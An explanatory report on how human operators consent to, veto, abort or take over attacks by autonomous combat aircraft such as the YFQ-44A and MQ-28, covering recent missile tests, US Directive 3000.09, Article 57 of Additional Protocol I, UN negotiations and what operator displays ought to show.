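# Human override, abort and mode changes in autonomous weapon engagement software

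## What does the software decide, and where can a person step in?

An uncrewed combat aircraft carries weapons and has nobody on board. Pilots on the ground flew earlier missile-firing drones over a radio link, but the newer aircraft fly themselves. The US Air Force's version, the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), is a jet that flies beside crewed fighters and takes orders from a person. Stassis (2026) reported in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* that the service wants 500 CCAs ready for combat by 2032, within a planned fleet of 1,000. Two American designs are furthest along, the YFQ-44A Fury from the defence company Anduril and the YFQ-42A Vengeance from General Atomics, which also makes the Predator and Reaper drones. Boeing and the Royal Australian Air Force are testing a similar aircraft, the MQ-28 Ghost Bat.

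Software in these aircraft now does much of what a fighter pilot does in an attack, and a person supervises it. An override is any human action that replaces the software's decision. The supervisor's power to override depends on the mode, the setting that fixes which actions the software may take alone and which need a person. How useful this supervision is depends on when in the attack the person can act.

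### One engagement from start to finish

An engagement is the sequence from detecting a possible target to the weapon's effect on it. The example here is an uncrewed fighter on patrol with a radar-guided missile, supervised by one person in a crewed jet or at a ground station. Air forces publish little detail about how they divide decisions between software and people, so this section describes a generic division.

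The first step is detection, in which the aircraft's sensors pick up energy from something in the sky and the software marks a point on a display. The supervisor can point the sensors elsewhere, move the patrol area, or add a report from another aircraft. Signals that the software filters out as noise are much harder to question, because the supervisor never sees them.

Tracking joins successive detections into a track, which is an estimate of one object's position, height, speed and heading. Two aircraft flying close together can merge into one track, or a track can jump from one aircraft to its neighbour when their paths cross. A supervisor who suspects either error can drop the track or ask for a second sensor.

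During identification, the software gives the track a label such as friendly, hostile, civilian or unknown, and may include a measure of confidence. This is often where a person can add the most information, such as a flight plan, a radio call or knowledge of where friendly aircraft are supposed to be. A wrong label that isn't corrected at this step will affect every later one.

The software then computes an intercept solution, its prediction of where and when a weapon or aircraft would meet the moving target. The prediction rests on an assumption about what the target will do next, and it can change greatly if that assumption is wrong. In a made-up example, the target is 60 kilometres away and the gap closes at 500 metres per second, so the two meet in two minutes. If the target turns away and the gap closes at only 100 metres per second, they meet in ten minutes, and a missile may run out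 of energy long before that. A supervisor can leave the calculation to the software but has to know what it assumes and how old the track is. The supervisor can reject the solution, ask for another approach, or close off a piece of airspace.

Next the software proposes an attack, specifying the target, weapon and time. If there are several targets, it also ranks them. The supervisor can reorder the list, pick another target, wait or refuse. If the mode requires authorisation, the software then does little more than prompt a person to decide. Before releasing the missile, the software checks that the conditions for firing still hold. The supervisor may or may not be able to cancel between the check and the release.

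The missile steers itself during flight, and towards the end its seeker homes on whatever it has locked on to. Whether the weapon accepts commands after launch determines what a person can still change. Once the weapon has had its effect, the supervisor can no longer change this attack but can still prevent the next one.

Real engagements are less orderly than this. Tracking continues throughout, and ideally identification does too. A supervisor may authorise an attack because the target's label looked sound, then learn twenty seconds later that it was wrong.

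### Consent, veto, abort and manual takeover

The supervisor's controls differ most in what happens when the supervisor does nothing. Where consent is required, the software may not proceed until the supervisor approves, so there is no attack if the supervisor is distracted, unsure or cut off by a failed radio link. A veto button might look identical on a screen, but it only stops an action that will otherwise go ahead, so in those same situations the attack proceeds.

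An abort is a command that ends an engagement already under way, unlike a refusal of consent, which comes before anything is in motion. It works only within the abort window, the period in which it can still prevent the weapon's effect. After an abort, the system should go to a safe state, a defined condition in which it cannot attack. In a manual takeover, the person assumes direct control of the aircraft or weapon and does the job the software was doing, which takes more time and attention than pressing a button. Manual takeover does little to stop a missile already in the air if the person can control only the aircraft that launched it.

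Vetoes, aborts and manual takeovers are all overrides, but consent strictly is not, because the software has not yet decided anything that a person needs to reverse. An aircraft may have several of these controls at once, such as consent before release and an abort afterwards. The supervisor also shapes the attack before it starts by setting the patrol area, permitted targets and time limits. These limits are easy to overlook in debates about controls, but they may determine more of what happens than the controls do.

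### How US policy draws the line

The US government classifies weapons by who selects the target. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) defines target selection narrowly as identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. Three other definitions depend on this one.

- An **autonomous weapon system** can, once somebody has activated it, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
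- An **operator-supervised autonomous weapon system** is an autonomous one whose design lets operators intervene and terminate engagements before unacceptable damage occurs, including when the weapon system fails.
- A **semi-autonomous weapon system** should, once activated, engage only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

An autonomous weapon remains autonomous, rather than semi-autonomous, when a veto or an abort is added so that a person can supervise it. The classification also depends on how narrowly the operator defines the target group. The department counts a particular flight of enemy aircraft as a specific target group, but not a general class such as one model of aircraft. An operator who orders an attack on a particular flight of four jets has therefore selected the targets, even if the software decides the order in which to attack them,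 while one who orders an attack on any jet of that model within a defined area of airspace has left the selection to the software.

The semi-autonomous category also allows more autonomy than its name suggests. The department lets the software acquire, track and identify potential targets, cue them to the operator, prioritise the selected ones, decide when to fire and guide the weapon in the last part of its flight, provided the operator still decides which targets to engage. The category also includes "fire and forget" missiles, even those that lock on to a target only after launch. With these, operators rely on tactics and procedures to make it likely that only the selected target is in the seeker's view when it switches on.

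People commonly say that a human is "in the loop" when the weapon needs that person's approval, and "on the loop" when the person watches and can intervene. These terms do not describe how much the person knows independently of the software. For example, two supervisors might each press a button to approve a shot. One found the aircraft on radar, identified it from several sources and asked the software only to fly the intercept. The other saw a red symbol appear beside a recommendation. Both are in the loop, and both weapons could count as semi-autonomous, but only the first supervisor has much independent basis for refusing. The terms also imply a single loop, when one aircraft may need a person's consent to release a missile, let a person veto a change of course and allow no intervention in the missile's last seconds.

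### Four functions that designers can automate separately

Research on human factors, the study of how people work with machines, offers a better vocabulary. *Automation* (2003), a chapter in the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently performing a function that a human used to perform. Under this definition, it makes sense to consider each function separately. An influential older approach instead placed automation on a single scale of ten levels.

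Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offered a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They separated four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. They proposed that a designer can set the level of automation for each function independently, from fully manual to fully automatic.

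In the engagement above, detection is acquisition. Tracking is partly acquisition and partly analysis, because the sensor supplies returns and the software must decide which belong together. Identification and the intercept solution are analysis. The proposal and the authorisation are both parts of choosing, which the software and the person share. Release and flight are action. A weapon can therefore acquire, analyse and act almost entirely automatically while a human still makes the choice. This seems to be what most official descriptions of uncrewed fighters mean by human control.

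Parasuraman and colleagues also warn that automation changes what a person does, as well as taking over tasks, and can impose new demands for coordination. When software has acquired and analysed the information, the supervisor chooses among its outputs, and even a freely made choice can rest on a mistaken track. The model does not address time, however, so knowing that a human chooses does not establish whether they had two seconds or two minutes, or whether they could reverse the choice.

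### What the missile tests of 2025 and 2026 show

An Australian test gives the clearest example of tasks split between people. Boeing (2025) announced on 9 December that an MQ-28 had destroyed a fighter-class target drone with an AIM-120, a medium-range radar-guided missile. Three aircraft took off from separate places: the MQ-28, an F/A-18F Super Hornet fighter and an E-7A Wedgetail, a converted airliner carrying a large surveillance radar and its operators. In the air, an operator on the E-7A took custodianship, or control, of the MQ-28 to oversee safety and the engagement. The Super Hornet identified and tracked the target, and all three aircraft shared the data. The MQ-28 then adjusted its position, received authorisation from the E-7A and fired.

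Boeing calls this an autonomous weapon engagement, but "autonomous" describes the manoeuvring and the shot much better than the decision behind them. Acquisition and analysis took place largely on another aircraft, and the company does not say whether the Super Hornet's crew or its software classified the target. The person who authorised the shot relied on a track from one aircraft to release a weapon from another, an arrangement that "in the loop" hardly describes. It also illustrates the coordination problem, since an objection from the fighter's crew would presumably have had to reach the E-7A operator in time.

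The first American shot followed in July 2026, when a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 over the Mojave Desert at a purely digital target. In *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026), published on 15 July by the US military's media service, DVIDS, the Air Force said that these aircraft will not autonomously employ weapons and that the decision to release one stays "exclusively with a human operator". That seems hard to reconcile with a statement in the same release by General Dale White, who manages the Pentagon's most critical weapons programmes, that the aircraft can run the weapon employment sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

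The four functions resolve most of the contradiction because a person makes the choice and software carries it out. But the word "parameters" is still ambiguous. It could mean one track that the pilot has picked, which would be semi-autonomous under the directive's definitions, or a region of sky and a type of aircraft, which would not. The Air Force's statement does not specify the test's parameters.

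Accounts also differ on what the software and the people involved each did in July. According to Anduril, whose account appears in 45eNord.ca's *Le « drone de chasse » YFQ-44A Fury a tiré son premier missile AIM-120* (2026), its Lattice software received a target track, an operator tasked the aircraft to engage, and the aircraft fired as directed. New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* (2026) reports that the onboard computer sought out the target and computed the intercept, and that the only human intervention was a ground supervisor's command to fire.

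Anduril's wording deserves more weight than New Atlas's. A track that the software took in may have come from outside the aircraft, and an ordinary sensor cannot detect a digital target. New Atlas also described the missile as live, but an Air Force spokesperson called it inert (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*). The official statements are consistent with a human giving the fire command, but they do not support the claim that nobody intervened at any other point.

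The difference between "tasked the aircraft to engage" and "gave the command to fire" could matter more than it seems. If the operator's order triggered the release at once, almost no time passed between consent and launch. If the operator assigned the target and the software then manoeuvred and chose when to fire, consent came before launch by an unknown interval. An abort would be most useful during that interval, when the target might have turned or the label changed.

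Less is public about the YFQ-42A's shot in November 2026. The aircraft fired an AIM-120 from its internal weapons bay, again at a digital target (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition from internal weapons…*). General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Complete Weapons Shot Using YFQ-42 CCA* (2026) focuses on the bay's benefits for stealth and aerodynamics and does not mention who authorised the launch. A human presumably did, because the Air Force's July rule covers the whole programme. The Air Force also said that earlier flights with inert weapons had checked the data link between aircraft and weapon and ensured that the aircraft executed operator commands precisely (quoted in Rogoway, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile And Did It From Its Weapons Bay*). It did not specify whether those commands included one to stop.

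### Directing an aircraft from another cockpit

In early October 2026 an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A in flight. The test did not include a missile launch, but it comes closer to how the Air Force means to use these jets. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) quotes the Air Force's description of the pilot as a "quarterback" who issued high-level tactical directives to a single drone. Software on the YFQ-44A interpreted the directives in real time and turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. Crewed fighters had flown alongside both American designs that summer without controlling them.

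The Air Force had tried the idea on an older General Atomics jet, the MQ-20 Avenger. In October 2025 an F-22 pilot oversaw and directed one from a tablet in the cockpit, according to FlightGlobal's *F-22 successfully controls uncrewed MQ-20 in demonstration flight*. An exercise that the company announced in February 2026 added patrol patterns and simulated engagements of airborne threats, according to Air Force Times' *F-22 Raptor, MQ-20 drone complete manned-unmanned flight exercise* (2026). General Atomics' president said at the time that the autonomy software could use onboard sensors to make independent decisions as well as carry out the F-22's commands.

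With a high-level order, the person makes their choice earlier in the sequence. A pilot who orders an attack on one particular aircraft has selected a target in the directive's sense. An order to deal with threats to the north may leave the selection to the software, even though a pilot gave the order and is watching. The public does not know which kind of order the F-22 pilot gave in October. Airforce Technology reported that the Air Force did not disclose the manoeuvres, the simulated combat tasks or any details of the autonomy software. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the pilot practised calling off an attack that the drone had begun.

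### What nobody has said about stopping an attack

The public accounts of the missile shots also don't explain whether the operator could cancel one. Boeing describes an authorisation and then a destroyed target, Anduril's statement goes straight from the operator's order to the launch, and General Atomics mentions neither an order nor a way to cancel one. The Air Force comes closest to an answer in its July statement on DVIDS, where it says that a human operator "maintains command and control of the platform at all times". That suggests the operator could cancel an order before launch, as long as the radio link held. The statement doesn't give a deadline for cancelling, a safe state to which the aircraft would return, or a rule for an aircraft that loses its link after somebody has authorised a shot. It also refers only to control of the platform. The operator can't control a missile after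 launch unless the missile also accepts commands, and the Air Force doesn't say whether it does.

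## What do law and policy require of the operator's controls?

The Air Force and its contractors have not said how late an operator can stop an attack, and no public rule sets a deadline. International law requires people to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. American policy requires an interface that trained operators can understand and use to switch off the weapon's functions. Neither requires a person to approve every shot.

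### The duty to call off an attack

The main legal duty comes from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 57(2)(b), an attacker must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection. The same applies if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. In air combat, the clearest case is a track labelled hostile that turns out to be an airliner.

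Australia and Britain are parties to the treaty. The United States signed but never ratified it, though the Pentagon's law-of-war manual lists cancelling or suspending an attack among the precautions a commander may need to take.

Article 57 places the duty to verify targets on those who plan or decide upon an attack, but its clause on cancelling an attack does not specify who must do it. When Britain ratified the treaty in 1998, it declared that the duty to cancel applies only to people with both the authority and the practical possibility to do so. This works well enough for a pilot dropping a bomb from her own aircraft, but less well for a team like the one in Australia's MQ-28 test. The fighter crew tracking the target might have recognised an airliner if the target had been one, but they had no command that could stop the missile. The authority to cancel lay with an operator on another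 aircraft.

The words "becomes apparent" in Article 57 are harder to apply when nobody is watching. Read literally, they create no duty for a supervisor who has looked away or whose link has dropped, because nothing has become apparent to that person. An air force could then reduce its duty by showing its operators less. This reading is hard to defend because Article 57 also requires constant care to spare civilians and all feasible precautions in choosing the means of attack. A commander who sends a weapon that nobody will watch has chosen a means of attack and must justify that choice on what they knew at launch.

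The aircraft's own sensors might sometimes pick up the evidence, such as a transponder code that airliners use, but the software might never pass it to a person. The Pentagon's manual states that the law of war puts obligations on people, not weapons, so on that reading the software can't breach Article 57. Whether a person has breached it seems to depend on whether somebody could feasibly have designed the system to alert someone.

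Article 57 doesn't require an abort control as such. Many lawful weapons, such as artillery shells, can't be recalled after launch. But the less an attacker can do after launch, the more depends on the check before it. If a missile reaches its target in thirty seconds, what the crew knew at release is probably still true at impact. That information may well be out of date if a weapon circles for an hour searching for a target. A long gap between the last human check and the weapon's effect is therefore hard to justify without an abort control, and an attacker who gave up the ability to cancel would need very tight limits on where the weapon could search and what it could strike.

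### What Directive 3000.09 requires of the interface

American policy addresses the controls more directly. The 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also sets requirements for the interface.

The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators. The directive's example is a display that clearly indicates which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. Such a display helps prevent mode error, in which an operator does something that would be right in the mode they believe is active but is wrong in the actual mode. For example, a supervisor may make this error by doing nothing because they believe the aircraft is waiting for consent, when it will fire unless somebody objects.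 Because the requirement applies to trained operators, a display that would confuse an untrained person can still meet it. The military services must certify that their operators have been trained.

The interface must also provide transparent feedback on system status. A display could report status correctly, showing that the missile is armed, the link is working and the aircraft is in its autonomous mode, without showing why the software considers a track hostile. Another clause goes further and calls for technologies and data sources that "relevant personnel" can audit and explain. But those personnel could be engineers or accident investigators, and the clause doesn't require that an operator be given the explanation during an attack.

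Finally, operators need clear procedures to activate and deactivate system functions. Deactivating a function is different from aborting an attack. For example, switching off automatic target selection might prevent the next engagement without stopping a missile already in the air. The directive doesn't state how quickly deactivation must take effect or what safe state the system must return to.

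The department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, also call for the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. This helps when software malfunctions, but it is less clear that it covers a missile working as designed against an aircraft that somebody has misidentified.

Only operator-supervised autonomous weapons have to let a person terminate an engagement, because the department defines them that way. Semi-autonomous weapons have no such requirement, presumably because a person has already chosen the target. But that person may learn a moment later that the choice was wrong, and would then need to abort just as much as the operator of a supervised weapon.

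### When an engagement leaves its limits

The directive also requires a stop that doesn't depend on the operator noticing anything. Designers must build weapons to complete engagements within a timeframe, a geographic area and other constraints that match the commander's and operator's intentions. A weapon that can't do so must terminate the engagement or obtain further input from the operator before continuing.

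Suppose a pilot authorises an attack within a certain block of airspace for the next three minutes. If the target crosses the boundary or the time runs out, the system has to break off or refer back to the pilot. This protection depends on how well people set the limits, because the system can't enforce a boundary that nobody entered.

It also does little about mistaken identity. If the software has labelled an airliner as a bomber and the airliner stays inside the block, an attack on it would satisfy the time and area limits. A limit on the type of target wouldn't help either, because the software would apply it to the wrong label. Article 57 covers this case, but it relies on a person discovering the mistake. The combination therefore protects least against an attack on the wrong aircraft inside the block while the supervisor is busy with something else.

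### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The department first issued the directive in 2012. Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 update, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change", according to Inside Defense. The department's announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), also emphasised continuity, including the duty to use these weapons with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. That description fits the update as a whole, but several smaller changes affect the operator's controls.

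| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an engagement | Timeframe | Timeframe, geographic area and other constraints |
| If the weapon can't keep to them | Terminate, or seek operator input before continuing | Terminate, or obtain operator input before continuing |
| Understandable interface | No example | Example of a display that separates the operator's actions from the system's |
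| Feedback on status | Traceable | Transparent |
| Lost communications | Uncrewed semi-autonomous systems must not select and engage new targets | No equivalent rule |
| Waiver in urgent need | Cannot cover the legal review | No such exception in the waiver clause |

Under the Department of Defense's 2012 wording, a designer could argue that a weapon which sent a query, received no reply and carried on had sought input. The 2023 wording replaced "seek" with "obtain", and a weapon that receives no reply has not obtained input. An operator's silence therefore counts as a refusal, at least once the engagement has left its limits.

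In 2012 the department required that semi-autonomous systems on uncrewed platforms be unable to select and engage new targets by themselves when communications degraded or failed. The 2023 text omits this requirement, but it lists degraded communications among the causes of failure, and designers have a general duty to minimise the probability and consequences of failures.

The department removed its 2012 rule on what a system does when communications fail, but the classification rules partly replace it. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A semi-autonomous weapon avoids this review only if it has no mode in which its designers intend it to work autonomously. An aircraft built to start choosing its own targets when the radio fails would have such a mode, and would need the review. However, this 2023 test depends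 on what the designers intended rather than on what the system does when communications fail.

Neither version covers the case where a person authorises an attack and the link then fails. Even the 2012 rule applied only to targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. An aircraft that lost contact could therefore finish attacking the chosen target and comply with both versions, provided it stayed within its limits, even though nobody could call off the attack.

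### No rule that a human must be in the loop

The directive doesn't require a human in the loop or use that phrase, though news reports have often said it has such a requirement. The department instead provides a procedure for approving autonomous weapons. The 2023 text drops the word "human" before "operator" in several places, but this doesn't allow software to replace the operator, because the department defines an operator as a person.

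Some autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, including operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they engage materiel targets. In 2023 the department added an exemption for operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles, whether or not the attack is sudden or massed. An uncrewed fighter that fired on an approaching aircraft to protect itself might fall within this exemption, depending largely on whether a crewed aircraft counts as materiel. The directive leaves the definition of that term to the department's dictionary.

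The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior review for urgent military need. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, criticised the waiver as a loophole when it reviewed the original directive in 2013. The 2023 waiver clause no longer excludes the legal review from what can be waived, but a separate provision still requires the services to conduct one. A legislative text, AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, would require notification of such waivers under federal law.

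The Air Force has promised that only a human operator will decide to release a weapon from the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which is stricter than the directive requires. The promise covers only this programme, and the Air Force could loosen it without changing the directive, though an autonomous version would probably then need senior approval.

Compliance is harder to judge than the wording. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of ten officials working on ten military AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's responsible-AI tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects out of more than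 300 is a small sample, some were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. But such uncertainty about monitoring would be a problem for an autonomous weapon nearing service, because the senior officials have to verify that a monitoring regime is in place before they approve fielding.

### The update that has not visibly arrived

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June 2026. It gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an updated version of the directive and required a review every year after that. (Department of War is a secondary name for the Department of Defense, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains.)

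The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update to its 2023 directive by early December 2026. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), published on 2 December, describes the timetable for a new headquarters that will bring the military's drone programmes together, but does not mention a revised directive. The omission is weak evidence, since the article is about something else and the Pentagon could have issued a new text without releasing it.

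The memorandum only partly indicates what an update would contain. It calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command and are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action when necessary. Giving a supervisor a veto or an abort could satisfy that definition, even if the supervisor never consented to the attack. The memorandum also requires that no company be able to disable or degrade an AI system that US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval, which rules out a stop control that only the manufacturer knows about.

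Outside experts disagree about how much of the directive needs rewriting. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should expand to include the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. The directive currently covers only weapon systems, so a program that only recommends targets to a commander may fall outside its interface rules. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favours a more modest update. CSIS has the better case on operator controls, because a supervisor who approves a target on the advice of separate software needs to understand that software as much as the weapon.

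### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The Pentagon's targeting doctrine sets out how US forces decide what to attack. The military approved a revised version in April 2026 without announcing it. Bloomberg reporters saw the document, and NDTV published their account as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future says that humans initiate actions in current systems, and looks ahead to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

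For the operator, that would be much like moving from giving consent to holding a veto. The doctrine goes further, suggesting that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances may require "completely autonomous systems". The published account does not indicate what a person monitoring them could still stop.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The statement describes present practice, so it doesn't contradict a chapter about the future or show what the department will permit later. The official didn't define "critical operational decisions".

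The doctrine also doesn't authorise any particular weapon. The directive requires the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to write doctrine that complies with it, so a weapon that initiated its own attacks would still need senior approval unless one of the exceptions applied. The new chapter acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them. Outsiders can't compare the full wording because the latest public edition dates from 2018.

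### Britain's approach

Britain's nearest equivalent to the American directive is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in 2024. It applies to military AI generally, including software that only advises people, so it covers some systems that the directive does not. It implements ethical principles from 2022 and makes named senior officers responsible for ensuring that their organisations follow them.

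The 2022 policy behind it requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That involvement can be real-time supervision or setting the system's operating parameters beforehand. A British operator might therefore have an abort button, or might have exercised all their control before take-off. Like the Pentagon, the ministry leaves the choice to be made weapon by weapon. This is reasonable given how much weapons differ, but it makes it hard for an outsider to say that any particular design has too little control.

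### Human judgment or human control?

These texts reflect a long dispute over two phrases. The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", while Human Rights Watch and many governments want a treaty that requires "meaningful human control".

The United States made its fullest case in a paper submitted to UN talks in 2018. It argued that "appropriate" has to be flexible because the right amount of human involvement varies with the weapon, the setting and the function. It also argued that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve whatever the machine recommends has control over the weapon but exercises hardly any judgment. Conversely, people can exercise judgment in advance, when they decide how an automated weapon will work and where to use it.

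Human Rights Watch objects that "appropriate" sets no minimum, and that the government building the weapon decides what is appropriate. It argues for the stronger word, "control", because control includes the power to act on a judgment. This is a good argument for aborts, because a supervisor who correctly judges that a target is civilian still needs a way to stop the missile. The American point about reflexive approval is also right, but it is a reason to require both judgment and control. A 2025 working draft from the UN's expert group combined the two.

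Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects people can't adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it proposes limits on targets, duration, area and scale, together with human supervision that allows timely intervention and deactivation. Of the three, this position comes closest to requiring an abort control, although "timely" must still be defined as a specific time for each weapon.

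The United States has responded to such proposals by saying that existing law already governs these weapons and that automation can reduce harm to civilians by making attacks more accurate. The Red Cross agrees that existing law applies, but News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports its concern that people will struggle to comply with that law if they can't predict or limit what the weapon does. Greater accuracy doesn't remove this concern, since a very accurate missile can still hit an aircraft that the software has misidentified.

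### What the November 2026 conference decided

The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2019 its members endorsed a non-binding principle that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons. Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it would be legally binding.

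Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed opening negotiations on a binding agreement. About 100 states supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so any one of the three could have blocked the proposal. The Guardian reported that Russia also dragged out the proceedings, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

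On 21 November, the parties gave the experts until 2028 to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity and pointed to an October resolution of a UN General Assembly committee, in which 163 states had called for negotiations on an instrument. Critics including Human Rights Watch saw the result as "pushing the can down the road", according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The experts still have to settle whether states must build in a way for people to intervene or may keep deciding that for themselves.

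## What should the operator be shown before deciding?

A supervisor needs a way to stop an attack and enough information to decide whether to stop it. The target is usually too far away to see, so most of that information has to come from a display. The US directive leaves the contents of that display largely to the designer. An interface is transparent to the extent that it shows the operator what the software is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen next. In experiments, transparency has often helped people reject bad advice, mainly when the display gave them information they could check themselves.

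### What a supervisor needs in order to judge a proposal

Suppose the software proposes an attack on an aircraft 60 kilometres away. The table lists what the supervisor would need to know, with made-up entries for one display.

| What the supervisor needs to know | What the display might show |
|---|---|
| What the software takes the target to be | Hostile fighter |
| The evidence for that | Radar signature; no reply to a friendly-identification signal |
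| The evidence against it | Steady climb along a civilian air route |
| How old the data are | Radar track: 4 seconds. List of civilian flights: 40 minutes |
| How certain the label is | 70% hostile, 25% civilian, 5% friendly |
| What the software will do next | Turn north, then launch one missile |
| What happens if the supervisor does nothing | No launch, because this mode requires consent |
| How long remains | 35 seconds to decide |

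Designers can easily leave out evidence against the software's identification of a target. The software combines many clues into one answer, and the operator won't see the clues that pointed the other way unless the display is deliberately designed to show them. An operator who sees only "70% hostile" can't tell whether the doubt comes from a faint radar return or from the aircraft's position on an airline route. Another radar sweep might settle a doubt about a faint return, but if the doubt is about an airline route, the attack should wait until somebody has checked the civilian traffic.

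The display also needs to show how old each clue is. A fresh radar track can make the whole picture look current when the list of civilian flights used to assign the label is forty minutes old.

The display should state what will happen if the supervisor does nothing, to guard against mode error. The countdown should end at the last moment when the supervisor's decision can still take effect. A countdown to the missile's impact would suggest that the supervisor has more time than they do.

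### Why a single line hides uncertainty

The simplest display of an intercept solution is a line from the target's present position to the point where the missile should meet it. The line looks equally certain along its whole length, but the prediction gets less reliable the further ahead it extends.

A target flying at 250 metres per second covers 30 kilometres in two minutes. If the software's estimate of its heading is wrong by 10 degrees, the target ends up about five kilometres from the predicted point even if it flies straight. The error grows faster if the target turns. A moderate turn, with a sideways acceleration equal to gravity, takes the target about half a kilometre off its original straight path after ten seconds and nearly two kilometres after twenty.

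A displayed range shows this uncertainty as a wedge that widens with time, along with the earliest and latest times of intercept. The supervisor might then notice an airline route that crosses the wedge but not the predicted line. An unusually wide wedge also gives the supervisor reason to check whether the track is old or the sensor is performing poorly.

Showing a range of likely paths as a wedge has its own problems. People may read the wedge's edge as a hard limit, so the display has to state what share of the likely paths it covers, such as nine in ten. Readers of hurricane forecasts make a related mistake when they think the cone around a storm's predicted path shows the storm's size. A wedge also misleads when the target has two options, such as pressing on or turning for home, because the middle of the wedge may be the least likely place to find it. Showing two separate paths would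 be more accurate. With several targets on the screen, overlapping wedges could become unreadable.

Civilian shipping has a similar display problem. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, reviewed 100 studies of autonomous ships and recommended showing on the chart how close two vessels will pass and how soon. The geometry resembles an intercept, although the ship's operator wants to avoid the meeting. A weapon operator also has to judge whether the target is legitimate, which ship operators usually don't. A drawing of the target's path can't show this, because the wedge can be very narrow even when the target is a mislabelled airliner.

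### Confidence in this target, not in targets generally

An operator who knows that a classifier, the software that assigns labels, is 99% accurate may still have little idea whether to believe its latest label. Suppose it correctly labels 99% of hostile aircraft and 99% of all others, and that one aircraft in 100 is hostile. Among 10,000 aircraft, it will correctly label 99 of the 100 hostile ones and wrongly label 99 of the 9,900 others as hostile, so half of its hostile labels will be wrong.

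McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, argued that knowing only a system's overall reliability makes it hard to decide case by case whether to follow its advice. In their experiment, 30 instructor pilots flew simulated approaches with a neural-network aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability. The others saw a continuously updated display of its confidence, including how that had changed over time. The pilots with the updated display had fewer ice-related stalls and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working.

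A supervisor needs that willingness to reverse after giving consent. If confidence in a hostile label falls from 90% to 60% while the aircraft is manoeuvring to fire, the supervisor has a reason to abort, but a display that froze the figure at the moment of consent would hide it.

In the experiment closest to weapon use, Helldin and colleagues (2014) showed operators of an automated target classifier how accurate the sensors were and how uncertain the classification was. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018) report in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* that the operators classified more targets correctly and trusted the system more, but took longer to decide and had a higher workload. In an engagement that lasts seconds, the extra time could cancel the benefit.

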